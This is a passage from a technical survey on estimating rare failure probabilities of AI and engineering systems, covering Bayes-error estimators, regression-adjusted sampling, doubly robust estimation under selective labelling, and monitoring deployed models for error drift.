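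Noshad and colleagues remove most of this bias by combining estimates at several radii. Suppose there is one feature and the bias at radius ε is roughly cε for some unknown c. The bias at radius 2ε is then roughly 2cε, so doubling the first estimate and subtracting the second cancels the bias, whatever c is. With two features there is also a term in ε², and weights of 3, −3 and 1 on the estimates at radii ε, 2ε and 3ε cancel both terms. With d features, they use more than d radii, all proportional to n^(−1/(2d)), and choose weights that cancel the first d powers of ε. The remaining bias is of order 1/(n·ε^d), which is n^(−1/2) at these radii. Noshad and colleagues therefore claim a mean squared error of order 1/n for any number of features.

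The number of features still matters, because the claim requires the class densities to have at least as many derivatives as there are features. The weights also grow quickly. With ten features and eleven evenly spaced radii, the largest weight is 462, so small random differences between the eleven estimates can become large errors. Compared with even spacing, spacing based on Chebyshev polynomials reduced the mean squared error in simulations with 1,600 cases by 10% with four features and by 92% with 100.

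The proof also has a weak step, where it takes the variance of the ratio at a single point to be of order 1/n. A ball of the chosen radius contains only about √n cases, so a variance of order 1/√n seems more likely. The claimed rate may still hold, because an error of about n^(−1/4) in the ratio causes bias mainly where the classes are nearly tied. If only a share n^(−1/4) of cases are that close to a tie, the total bias is still about n^(−1/2). But that limit on near-ties is a margin condition, which Noshad and colleagues do not assume.

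In simulations with known answers, their estimates approached the true value as the sample grew. They also estimated a Bayes error of 0.14% for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The best classifier they list had an error of 0.21%, but this is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, since nobody knows the true value and an estimate of zero would also have been below 0.21%. MNIST has 784 features, so the theory would require 784 derivatives.

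### When people supply the probabilities

The convergence rate doesn't depend on the number of features if someone can state r for each case, because the evaluator then doesn't need the features. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies this approach. The average of min(r, 1 − r) over n cases is unbiased, and its error shrinks as n^(−1/2). With 10,000 cases, it is within 0.007 of the true value with 95% confidence.

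People can't usually state r exactly, but an evaluator can ask m people to label each case and use the share who say yes, which reintroduces bias. With one label per case, the share is always 0 or 1, so the estimated Bayes error is zero. With three labels on a case where r is 0.5, the smaller of the yes and no shares averages 0.25 instead of 0.5. Ushio and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks as 1/m for cases well away from r = 0.5 but can shrink as slowly as 1/√m for cases close to it. Adding more cases with the same number of labels each does not reduce the bias.

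They calculated a limit on this bias for a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using 10,000 images with about 50 labels each. Their limit was 0.00276, compared with 0.557 from earlier theory. It is still too loose to be useful. The calculation assumes a Bayes error of at most 0.0005, and the estimate can't be negative, so we already know it can't be too low by more than 0.0005.

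Calibrated scores don't solve the problem either. Suppose half the cases are positive and the features identify them perfectly, so the Bayes error is zero. A score of 0.5 for every case is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 0.5. The same scores give the right overall rate of positives because that estimate is just the average score, whereas the Bayes error estimate averages min(r, 1 − r), which changes slope at r = 0.5. Ushio and colleagues show that isotonic calibration, which adjusts scores without changing their order, gives an estimate that converges to the true Bayes error if the original scores rank the cases correctly.

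Direct counting is unbiased, so removing bias can't make it converge faster. An estimator can converge faster than n^(−1/2) only if it reduces variance, relative to direct counting, by a factor that grows with n.

### Fitting a smooth function and averaging the residuals

Suppose that a simulator has no randomness, so that running it on an input x always returns the same number f(x), and that an engineer wants the average of f over d inputs, each between 0 and 1. Blanchet, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When can Regression-Adjusted Control Variates Help?*, analyse a method that splits n runs into two halves. The engineer fits a function f̂ to the first half and calculates the average of f̂ over all inputs. The second half then supplies a correction:

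estimate = average of f̂ + average of (f(x) − f̂(x)) over the second half

This is prediction-powered inference with f̂ as the classifier, except that f̂ keeps improving as n grows, so the residuals f(x) − f̂(x) shrink.

How fast they shrink depends on how smooth f is. The n/2 fitted points divide the d-dimensional cube into regions with a volume of about 1/n, so the distance from any input to its nearest fitted points is about n^(−1/d). If f has smoothness s, which roughly means s bounded derivatives, a good local fit has an error proportional to the distance to the power s. The residuals are therefore about n^(−s/d). Averaging n/2 of them divides the random error by about √n, which gives

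error ≈ n^(−1/2) × n^(−s/d) = n^(−1/2 − s/d)

Averaging f̂ without the correction would leave an error of up to n^(−s/d), so the correction is worth a factor of √n.

The table shows what this means for s = 2 and n = 10,000, with all constants set to 1.

| Inputs (d) | Error | Increase in n for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000001 | 5 times |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 10 times |
| 10 | 0.0016 | 27 times |
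| 100 | 0.0083 | 84 times |
| Plain sampling, any d | 0.01 | 100 times |

With two inputs, the error is much lower than for plain sampling. With 100 inputs it is only 17% lower, and for a probe that reads 4,000 activations, the formula gives a reduction of half a percent. Constant factors could cancel even the 17% reduction. For example, averaging over half the runs instead of all of them raises the random error by 41%, although the engineer can avoid most of this increase by swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates.

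Blanchet and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on this rate using n random points and smoothness alone. We can see why by dividing the cube into about n cells and adding a small bump to f in each, pointing up or down at random. The tallest bump that fits in a cell of width n^(−1/d) without making f less smooth than assumed has height about n^(−s/d), so it changes the average by about n^(−s/d)/n. A fixed share of the cells contain no sampled point, and the engineer can't know which way their bumps point. About n such random changes add up to √n times the size of one, which is n^(−1/2 − s/d), the same rate as before.

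The method also requires the average of f̂, which can take a lot of computation. If the engineer estimates this average from N random inputs, the error in the estimate is about 1/√N. To keep that error below n^(−1/2 − s/d), N must be at least n^(1 + 2s/d). With n = 10,000, s = 2 and d = 2, that is 10^12 evaluations of f̂.

*Speeding up Monte Carlo Integration* (2023) uses a simpler fit, which predicts each point from its nearest neighbour among the others, and proves the same rate for s up to 1. The fitted function is constant around each sampled point, so smoothness beyond s = 1 doesn't improve the rate. The gain is also small when there are many inputs. The method needs a second, larger sample to average the fitted function, but no further runs of the simulator.

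### Pass-or-fail results without randomness

A pass-or-fail result jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failure region, so it is not a smooth function of the input. Sampling can still converge faster than n^(−1/2) if the same input always gives the same result.

Divide the cube of inputs into n equal cells and draw one random input from each. Let qᵢ be the share of cell i that fails. The fraction of sampled inputs that fail is an unbiased estimate of θ, and its variance is

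(1/n²)·Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

A cell that lies wholly inside or outside the failure region has qᵢ equal to 1 or 0 and adds nothing to the variance. Only cells that the boundary crosses contribute, by at most 1/4 each. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the cube. If it is regular enough to have a finite area A, then cells of width n^(−1/d) cover it with about A·n^((d − 1)/d) of them, or A·n^(1 − 1/d). The variance is therefore at most about

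(A/4)·n^(1 − 1/d)/n² = (A/4)·n^(−1 − 1/d)

and the error shrinks as n^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)).

Suppose there are two inputs and the failure region is a square that covers 0.1% of the possibilities, so θ = 0.001, as in the running case. The square's sides are about 0.032 long. With 10,000 cells, each 0.01 wide, the boundary crosses about 13 of them. The standard error is then at most 18% of θ, compared with 32% for direct counting. With a million cells, the standard error is at most 0.6% of θ, compared with 3.2% for direct counting.

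The improvement begins only when the cells are smaller than the failure region. If the whole region fits inside one cell, a fraction nθ of that cell fails and the variance is nθ(1 − nθ)/n². For θ much smaller than 1/n, this is about θ/n, the same as for direct counting. A grid therefore doesn't help an evaluator who has too few samples to expect any failures.

A grid also becomes impractical when there are many inputs. Dividing each of d inputs into m parts gives m^d cells, a problem that *Star discrepancy bounds based on Hilbert space filling curve stratified sampling* (2023) identifies as the curse of dimensionality. With ten inputs, two parts per input give 1,024 cells and three give 59,049. With 100 inputs, two parts per input give about 10^30 cells.

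*Extensible grids* (He and Owen, 2014) solves the problem of awkward grid sizes with a Hilbert curve, a path that passes through every point of the cube. The method cuts the path into n equal stretches and picks a random point on each. Equal stretches fill equal volumes, and points close together on the path are also close together in the cube, so the stretches work like grid cells for any n. The paper proves that the variance is of order n^(−1 − 1/d) for regions with a regular boundary. For functions whose steepness is limited, it is of order n^(−1 − 2/d), the same rate as the regression method at s = 1. Both rates still approach the ordinary one as d grows.

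Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads points still more evenly, has an error of nearly 1/n for functions of bounded variation, a technical limit on how much a function moves up and down (Sorokin and Rao). According to He and Owen, an indicator of a region typically has infinite variation unless the region is made of boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The rate therefore isn't guaranteed for a failure region with a slanted or curved edge.

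### Guaranteed bounds for a simulator of limited steepness

An engineer who knows more about the simulator can avoid running it far from the boundary. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the simulator returns a number g(x), that the system fails when g(x) exceeds a threshold T, and that g is Lipschitz with a known constant L. The Lipschitz condition means that moving every input by at most t changes g by at most L·t.

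One simulator run can then classify a whole cube of inputs. In a cube of width w, every point is within w/2 of the centre in each coordinate. If g at the centre exceeds T by more than L·w/2, every point in the cube fails. If it is below T by more than that, every point passes. Otherwise the cube is uncertain, and the algorithm splits it into 2^d smaller cubes and runs the simulator at each of their centres. The total probability of the failing cubes is a lower bound on θ, and adding the probability of the uncertain cubes gives an upper bound.

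The gap between the bounds shrinks because the uncertain cubes all lie near the boundary. Bernard and colleagues assume a margin condition with κ = 1, so the volume of inputs within a given distance of the threshold is at most proportional to that distance. After k rounds, the cubes are 2^(−k) wide, and the uncertain ones have a total volume of order 2^(−k). Each cube has a volume of 2^(−kd), so about 2^(k(d − 1)) are uncertain. When d is at least 2, the number of runs n is of the same order, so the gap is about n^(−1/(d − 1)). With one input, the number of uncertain intervals stays bounded, and the gap shrinks exponentially with n.

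In a one-input example with a true failure probability of 0.0021, the gap was 0.0022 after four rounds, which is too wide to be much use. But each further round roughly halves the uncertain interval.

Bernard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee bounds that narrow at a faster rate under these assumptions. For any set of n points, two simulators can give the same results at every point but have failure probabilities that differ by about n^(−1/(d − 1)), so guaranteed bounds must include both probabilities.

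Sampling can converge faster if the engineer gives up the guarantee. Suppose the engineer uses n runs to find the uncertain cubes, which have total probability V, and then draws n more inputs at random from those cubes. The estimate is the lower bound plus V times the share of these inputs that fail. Its standard error is at most V/(2√n), so it shrinks as n^(−1/2 − 1/(d − 1)). The table compares the exponents, and a larger number means faster convergence.

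| Inputs (d) | Direct counting | One sample per cell | Guaranteed bounds | Bounds, then sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

With more than three inputs, guaranteed bounds converge more slowly than direct counting. Sampling within the uncertain cubes always converges faster than direct counting, but with 101 inputs the difference is negligible.

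These methods suit engineering models with a few physical inputs. A language model's input is a sequence of discrete tokens, and changing one token can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, so no useful Lipschitz constant is available. If an engineer assumes too small a constant, the algorithm can mark a cube as safe when part of it fails, and the bounds may then exclude the true probability.

### Random outcomes restore the ordinary rate

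Most AI systems also have random outcomes, and this alone is enough to bring the rate back to n^(−1/2). Suppose each run returns f(x) plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. Even a perfect fit can't predict the noise, so the residuals have a variance of about σ² + n^(−2s/d), and the error becomes

√((σ² + n^(−2s/d))/n)

With two inputs, s = 2, and n = 10,000, the error without noise was 0.000001. Noise of σ = 0.01 raises it to 0.0001. With the regression, the error is still a hundred times smaller than with plain sampling, but it now converges at the same rate, so a further tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many runs.

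Blanchet and colleagues let the noise itself shrink with the sample size, as n^(−γ), to study what happens in between. (This γ has nothing to do with the smoothness of the classes in Bayes-error estimation.) They prove that the best possible error is of order

n^(−1/2 − γ) or n^(−1/2 − s/d), whichever is larger

and that a nearest-neighbour fit achieves it for s below 1. Constant noise corresponds to γ = 0, which gives n^(−1/2).

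An evaluator could reduce the noise by averaging several runs of each input, but this doesn't improve the convergence rate in the total number of runs. Reducing the noise to n^(−γ) takes n^(2γ) runs per input, or n^(1 + 2γ) runs in total. The resulting error, n^(−1/2 − γ), is one over the square root of that total.

A language model that fails at random on a given prompt produces this kind of noise, which also causes the limit set by the features.

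Fixing the random seed makes the answer repeatable, but treating the random numbers as extra inputs does little to recover the faster rate. An answer of 500 tokens uses about 500 random numbers. Even if the failure region had a regular boundary in those 500 dimensions, taking one sample per cell would reduce the error at n = 10,000 by less than 1%.

### Rare events and unbounded values

Blanchet and colleagues also prove that when "rare and extreme events" are present, regression does not improve the convergence rate, and a truncated form of plain sampling is the best possible method. This theorem does not settle whether regression can improve the rate for rare failures of AI systems, because it concerns a different kind of event.

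They estimate the average of f(x)^q, where q is a whole number, for functions that can have tall, narrow peaks. The smoothness s and a second number p limit how tall a peak can be. A peak with a volume of 1/n can reach a height of about n^(1/p − s/d), and n random points miss it altogether more than a third of the time. Missing it changes the estimate by about

n^(q(1/p − s/d))/n = n^(q(1/p − s/d) − 1)

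If 1/p − s/d is above 1/(2q), the average of f^(2q) can be infinite, so plain sampling can have infinite variance. This is what Blanchet and colleagues mean by rare and extreme events. The exponent in the formula is then above −1/2, so even the best estimator converges more slowly than n^(−1/2).

For example, with p = 3, q = 2, s = 1 and d = 24, the best rate is n^(−5/12). Truncated sampling achieves it by cutting off every value above a height M that grows as n^(1/p − s/d), here n^(7/24). The cut-off causes some bias but prevents a single very large value from dominating the average. Regression can't do better because its n points are no more likely to land on the peak than those of plain sampling.

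A failure indicator equals 0 or 1, so it has no such peaks. Raising it to any positive power leaves it unchanged, and its variance is θ(1 − θ) however small θ is. Truncating it at 1 or higher doesn't affect direct counting. The theorem would be more relevant to estimating the average damage from failures, if a few of them could cause almost unlimited harm.

When failures are rare, the labels used to fit a regression may also include no failures. Suppose the evaluator in the running case has 1,000 verified labels and uses half of them for fitting. About 61% of the time, those 500 labels include no failures, and a regression fitted to them alone would predict zero everywhere. The estimate is then just the fraction of failures among the other 500 labels, with a standard error 41% higher than if the evaluator had counted failures in all 1,000.

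## When the labelled cases are not a random sample of deployment

A correction based on verified labels is unbiased only if the evaluator knows how likely each deployment input was to get a label. In a random sample, every input has the same chance. But the labelled cases often come from user complaints, deliberate attacks, inputs that a reviewer found suspicious, or an older version of the system.

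Suppose reviewers in the running case label half of the inputs the classifier flags and 1% of the rest. The classifier then flags about 36% of the labelled inputs, compared with 1.1% of inputs in deployment, and 2.9% of the labelled inputs are failures, which is 29 times the true failure probability. Untuned prediction-powered inference makes the error worse. It subtracts the classifier's average error on these labels, 0.326, from the deployment flag rate of 0.011, which gives an estimated failure probability of −0.31. Labelling more cases in the same way would not correct either estimate.

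### Two ways to undo the selection

As before, let r(x) be the failure probability of a case with features x, and let a(x) be the chance that such a case gets a verified label. Knowing either function is enough to remove the bias.

An evaluator who knows a(x) can give each labelled case a weight of 1/a(x). In the running case, a million inputs include 900 flagged failures and 100 unflagged ones. The reviewers label about 450 of the flagged failures and 1 of the unflagged ones. Weights of 2 and 100 turn these counts into 900 and 100, which add up to the correct total of 1,000. An evaluator who knows r(x) can average r(x) over all inputs, labelled or not.

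Learning r(x) from the labels, or reweighting them, works only if failures and non-failures with the same features are equally likely to be labelled. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random". User reports usually violate it, because people are more likely to report failures. If users report one failure in ten but only one non-failure in a thousand, reweighting the reports by the classifier's flag gives an estimate of 0.020, which is 20 times the true value.

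### The doubly robust estimator

In practice an evaluator often has to estimate both functions. Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning*, reviews an estimator that combines them. Let A be 1 if a case has a verified label y and 0 if not, and let r̂ and â be estimates of the two functions learned from separate data. The estimator averages over all n + N cases:

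θ̂ = average of [r̂(x) + A·(y − r̂(x))/â(x)]

The first term is the plug-in estimate. The second term corrects this estimate using the labelled cases, and is zero for every unlabelled case.

To find the bias, fix the features x. If labels are missing at random, A·(y − r̂) has mean a·(r − r̂), so the term in square brackets has mean r̂ + (a/â)(r − r̂). Subtracting the true value r leaves

(r̂ − r) − (a/â)(r̂ − r) = (r̂ − r)(â − a)/â

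and averaging over deployment inputs gives

bias = E[(r̂ − r)(â − a)/â]

The bias is zero if either estimate is exactly right, which is why statisticians call the estimator doubly robust. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is a product of two small errors. Suppose r̂ is 20% too high everywhere and â is 10% too high. The plug-in estimate is then 20% too high and weighting alone gives an estimate 9% too low, but the combined estimate is only 1.8% too high.

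If â is never below some positive number ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|bias| ≤ (1/ε) × (root mean squared error of r̂) × (root mean squared error of â)

The true bias can be much smaller, because the product may be positive for some inputs and negative for others.

### The n^(−1/4) condition

If a fixed share of cases gets labels, the total number of cases grows in proportion to n, and the sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2). If the errors in r̂ and â both shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), and the estimate eventually becomes variance-limited. If they shrink more slowly, the bound on the bias eventually exceeds the sampling error. The table shows the bound with all constants set to 1.

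| Error in each function | Bound on bias, n = 10,000 | Bound on bias, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/3) | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| n^(−1/4) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| n^(−1/5) | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| n^(−1/12) | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| Sampling error, for comparison | 0.01 | 0.001 |

If each error shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/5), their product shrinks at n^(−2/5), which gives 0.025 at 10,000 labels, compared with a sampling error of 0.01. If the bias is as large as the bound allows, it is 2.5 times the sampling error at 10,000 labels and 4 times at a million. The plug-in estimate would do much worse, since its bias could be as large as the error in r̂ itself, which is 0.16 at 10,000 labels.

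The two rates don't have to be equal. An error of n^(−2/5) in one function and n^(−1/5) in the other gives a product of n^(−3/5), which is small enough. An evaluator who understands how reviewers pick cases can therefore use a less accurate model of failures.

Whether a learner reaches n^(−1/4) depends on the function it must learn. For a function of d features with s bounded derivatives, the best possible rate is n^(−1/(2 + d/s)), so s must be more than half of d. Kennedy gives an example with 50 features and s = 5, where the rate is n^(−1/12), as in the fourth row of the table. A function that depends on only a few of its features can be much easier to learn, but it is hard to know whether a language model's failures depend on only a few features.

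### Labelling chances set by design

If the evaluator sets each input's chance of being labelled, â equals a and the bias is zero, however bad r̂ is. In the simplest case, labelling is random and every input has the same chance, n/(n + N). The second term of the estimator is then the unweighted average of y − r̂ over the labelled cases, and the result is essentially prediction-powered inference.

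The probability of labelling a case can also vary between inputs. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, describe a labelling policy for cases that arrive one at a time. The policy sets each case's labelling probability from its features and all earlier data, keeps that probability at or above a fixed minimum, and then uses it to decide at random whether to label the case. As in active measurement, dividing by these probabilities keeps the estimated risk unbiased with any predictor. One use they suggest is labelling a language model's real outputs to choose a safety classifier's threshold.

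In the running case, reviewers could label a random half of the flagged inputs and a random 1% of the rest. About 18,000 labels would then give an unbiased estimate with a relative standard error of 10%, close to the 17,000 needed with the best split. The labels that led to −0.31 would therefore be nearly as good as any an evaluator could collect. But the estimate is unbiased only if each input's recorded chance of being labelled is its real chance. If reviewers skip cases that are hard to judge, and those cases fail more often, the estimate will be biased again.

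### Separate samples for learning and estimating

The derivation of the bias treats r̂ and â as fixed, so the evaluator must learn them, like any trained classifier, from cases that are not used to compute the estimate. If a flexible learner memorised its training labels and the evaluator reused those cases, y − r̂ would be zero on them and the estimate would equal the biased plug-in value.

This sample splitting leaves fewer labels for the estimate, but cross-fitting recovers most of the loss. The evaluator randomly divides the cases into, for example, five groups, learns both functions from four of them, and applies the estimator to the fifth. The evaluator repeats this until each group has been held out once, then averages the five results to get the final estimate.

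Kennedy shows why splitting is enough to control this kind of overfitting. Here f̂ is the term in square brackets in the estimator, and f is the same term with the true functions. Given the training cases, the extra sampling error from using f̂ instead of f has mean zero and a variance of at most E[(f̂ − f)²]/n. It therefore becomes negligible compared with the ordinary sampling error as f̂ approaches f, however complex the learner is, but splitting does not change the product bias.

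Cross-fitting is difficult when failures are rare. If 1,000 randomly sampled cases include only one failure, the learner has no failures to train on when the evaluator holds out the group containing it.

### Higher-order corrections

*Higher order influence functions and minimax estimation of nonlinear functionals* (Robins, Li and colleagues, 2008) goes further by estimating the product bias and subtracting it. This is difficult because the errors in r̂ and â can't be observed directly. For a labelled case, y − r̂ equals r − r̂ plus noise, and for any case, A − â equals a − â plus noise. The noise is independent between different cases, so multiplying y − r̂ from one case by A − â from another with nearly the same features gives the product of the errors on average. Multiplying them within a single case does not work, because the label is available only when A is 1. A second-order correction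 therefore averages over pairs of different cases, and higher-order corrections use larger groups.

Higher-order corrections can in principle greatly reduce bias. *Assumption-lean falsification tests of rate double-robustness of double-machine-learning estimators* (2023) states that, for sufficiently smooth problems, a correction of order m leaves a bias proportional to the error raised to the power m + 1. With errors of order n^(−1/5), a second-order correction would leave a bias of order n^(−3/5), which is smaller than the sampling error.

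But Robins and colleagues show that exact corrections beyond the first order do not exist for averages of this kind because, roughly speaking, they would require pairs of cases with identical features. Approximate corrections describe the features with k chosen functions and can correct only the part of the bias that those functions capture. Even so, if r and a are equally smooth, an error of order n^(−1/2) is possible when s is more than a quarter of d, rather than more than half. In the example with 50 features and s = 5, the best possible error is n^(−2/7) if the distribution of inputs is known. At n = 10,000 that is 0.07, which is below the doubly robust estimator's bound of 0.22 but still seven times the sampling error.

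A larger k captures more of the bias but adds variance of order k/n². With n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, this adds about a tenth to a variance of 1/n, while k = 10,000 would double it. The corrections are also hard to compute, and *Stabilized Higher-Order Influence Functions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that few people use them in practice. The original version needs an estimate of the density of the inputs, which is hard to get with many features. A later version inverts a k × k matrix estimated from a separate sample, and becomes unstable as k approaches n. The paper proves that a more stable version, which estimates the matrix from the same sample, keeps the n^(−1/2) rate as long as k grows more slowly than n. A probe that reads 4,000 activations would still be too large for 1,000 labels, because the matrix would have no inverse.

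Statisticians disagree about how much to expect from these methods. In *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023) assume that an analyst knows how large the errors of two black-box learners might be but nothing else about the functions they estimate. They prove that, for three standard problems, no estimator then has a better worst-case convergence rate than one with a first-order correction, such as the doubly robust estimator. Later work extended the result to average treatment effects, which have the same mathematical form as a failure probability with missing labels.

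Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2026), in *On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models*, reply that an estimator can perform best in the worst case but worse than necessary in other cases. For two of the three problems, they show that a second-order estimator does better in some cases and, in large samples, is never noticeably worse. The bias in those two problems is a sum of squares, so removing part of it always helps.

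In the third problem, as in failure estimation, the bias is a sum of products of two different errors. Some of these products are positive and some negative, so they can partly cancel, and removing only part of the bias can make the total larger. Neither estimator is always better here. When failures are rare and the evaluator doesn't know how smooth r is, a much safer way to remove the bias is to choose cases for labelling at random and record each case's probability of being chosen.

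### Rare failures and inputs with no labels

If the learner's training data contain no failures and it predicts zero everywhere, the doubly robust estimator reduces to weighting and loses its protection against errors in â. If â is then 25% too high on the inputs that fail, the estimate is 20% too low.

Small labelling chances cause a second difficulty. If 10,000 of ten million inputs are labelled, the average chance is 0.001, so the factor 1/ε in the bound is at least 1,000. *Double Robust Semi-Supervised Inference for the Mean* (2021) studies selective labelling when the labelled share shrinks towards zero. It calls this setting decaying overlap and describes it as significantly more challenging than the usual missing-data problem. The error in â has to be small relative to a. Estimating a chance of 0.001 as 0.002 is an error of only 0.1 percentage points, but it halves the weight of every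 such case.

Some inputs may have no chance of getting a label, for instance because they are in a language that no reviewer reads. Let ρ be their share of deployment, and let θ₀ be the part of the failure probability that comes from all other inputs. The unlabelled group could fail never or always, so the data show only that

θ₀ ≤ θ ≤ θ₀ + ρ

If θ₀ is 0.001 and ρ is 1%, the failure probability could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.011. Estimating a failure probability of 0.001 to within 10% would require ρ to be below about one in ten thousand. A learned model will still produce predictions for inputs that the labelled cases don't cover, but there are no labels to correct those predictions. Extrapolated forecasts have the same weakness when a failure mode is missing from the evaluation set.

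### Shifts that reweighting can and cannot repair

Old labels, like old calibrated scores, stay useful when only the mix of inputs has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose flagged inputs become three times as common in the running case, while flagged and unflagged inputs are each as likely to fail as before. Reweighting the old labels gives the new failure probability, 0.0028, without new labels. The doubly robust estimator also applies here, with a(x) replaced by the probability that a case belongs to the old labelled set.

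Reweighting fails if r(x) changes. Suppose an update to the system introduces a new kind of failure that the classifier never flags, raising the failure probability of unflagged inputs from 0.0001 to 0.001. The overall failure probability nearly doubles, to 0.0019. The inputs and the flagged rate stay the same, so every estimate based on the old labels remains at 0.001. Detecting the change requires new labels, including a reasonable number for unflagged inputs.

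New inputs can also fall outside the range of the old ones, for example when attackers invent a technique absent from the labelled set. An evaluator can at least detect such inputs by comparing their features with those of the labelled inputs, and then send them for labelling. But if the features don't capture what is new about the attack, the shift looks like an unexplained change in r(x).

### Monitoring deployed systems

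*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses fresh labels to detect a rise in a model's average error. At each time step, the monitor receives one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, for which another model predicts labels. It combines the true and predicted labels using tuned prediction-powered inference, and raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the normal error plus a tolerance.

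The tests used an image classifier given increasingly noisy pictures and a small language model given harder questions from step 200. The table gives approximate time steps.

| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm, labels and predictions | Alarm, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Questions | 280 | 500 | 530 |

The predictions shortened the delay by about 20% on images and 12% on questions. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm on the image task during the test. Better predictions shortened the delay more. On the question task, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

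The monitor's limit on false alarms holds however the inputs change and however poor the predicted labels are, provided the labelled cases at each step are a random sample of that step's inputs. The method therefore handles change over time but not selective labelling. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most experiments, which is high.

Averaging over the whole deployment makes the monitor slow to react to late changes. If the error rises by twice the tolerance after 10,000 normal steps, the average takes another 10,000 steps to pass the limit. Rare failures would slow detection further. Even if an evaluator knows when the change began and there are no other complications, they need about 8,000 random labels for a doubling from 0.001 to 0.002 to equal two standard errors.

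The judge that supplies the labels may also change. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) considers a monitor in which a cheap judge scores every output and a stronger language model, treated as correct, scores a random sample. A drop in the strong judge's scores could mean that the product got worse or that the provider updated the judge. To tell these apart, Li keeps a fixed set of outputs with human labels and has the strong judge rescore them regularly. A change in the product cannot affect these scores, so a shift in them suggests that the judge changed.

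Li's tests work like a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new score at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. Without a change, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20, however often anyone checks it. An ordinary 5% significance test repeated after every observation has no such guarantee, and in Li's experiments it raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

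The method correctly attributed a change of judge version in all 60 runs and a stricter scoring prompt in 110 of 120 runs. In a separate test, quality dropped in only one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop, but one that pooled all topics never did, even when the strong judge scored 30% of outputs.

The fixed set can reveal only changes in how the judge scores outputs like those it contains. If an update makes the judge miss a new type of failure that is unlike any output in the set, the scores on the set stay the same.

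## Finding out which error dominates

Fresh labels can expose a bad estimate after release, but people disagree about whether an evaluator can detect one earlier. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue persuasively that a common test, which takes a small estimated variance as a sign that an importance sampling estimate has converged, is fundamentally flawed. Other checks can expose a large bias before release, but ruling out a small one is much harder.

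### Scatter is the same with or without bias

Suppose a method's estimates are all too high by the same amount, b. Subtracting b from each estimate would also lower their average by b, so the distance between each estimate and the average would not change, and no measure of scatter can reveal b.

The bootstrap, a common way to get a confidence interval, draws new samples with replacement from the collected cases and recalculates the estimate on each. The new samples contain the classifier's mistakes, so the recalculated estimates have the same bias. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the 95% bootstrap interval from Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 7.9 to 17.3 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates moved the interval further from the truth, with Gemma 19.4 to 49.3 points behind.

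Repeating a whole simulation doesn't solve the problem either. A standard check on Metropolis–Hastings sampling runs several chains and compares the variation between their averages with the variation within each chain. If all the chains miss the same region, their averages are similar and the simulation passes. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that an inaccurate simulation can pass this check with a probability too large to ignore.

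In importance sampling, even the estimated variance can be far too small. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples amounts to flipping a fair coin 100 times and reweighting the results to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The goal is to estimate the average weight, which is exactly 1. In 1,000 repetitions of the 100 flips, the largest number of heads is usually about 65, but the 70% coin gives more than 65 heads about 84% of the time. The estimate is typically about 0.2, with an estimated standard error of about 0.1. Both are too small because the sample is missing the results with the largest weights.

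The weights are a better warning sign. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of all the weights and averaging the result over repeated runs. In the coin example, one weight often makes up more than a quarter of the total. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) also looks for a reliability check that needs only the observed weights.

Such checks still can't detect a failure mode that was never drawn. In a counterexample from Chatterjee and Diaconis, one of a million equally likely outcomes has about half of the target's probability. A run of 10,000 draws usually misses that outcome, so it passes the check but gives about half the true value. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) warns of the same problem with rare events.

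### An estimate that settled at the wrong value

Xing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HOLMES*, found this kind of error in simulations estimating how often small manufacturing variations make a memory circuit read data too slowly. They compared several importance-sampling methods with direct counts from 61,000 to 100,000 simulations. The stopping rule measured how much recent estimates varied relative to their average.

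The table shows the results for one of the older methods, called OPT, on circuits with different numbers of varying quantities.

| Varying quantities | Direct count | OPT estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 0.0361 | 0.0390 | 7.9% |
| 576 | 0.0114 | 0.0119 | 4.0% |
| 756 | 0.00879 | 0.0000113 | 99.9% |

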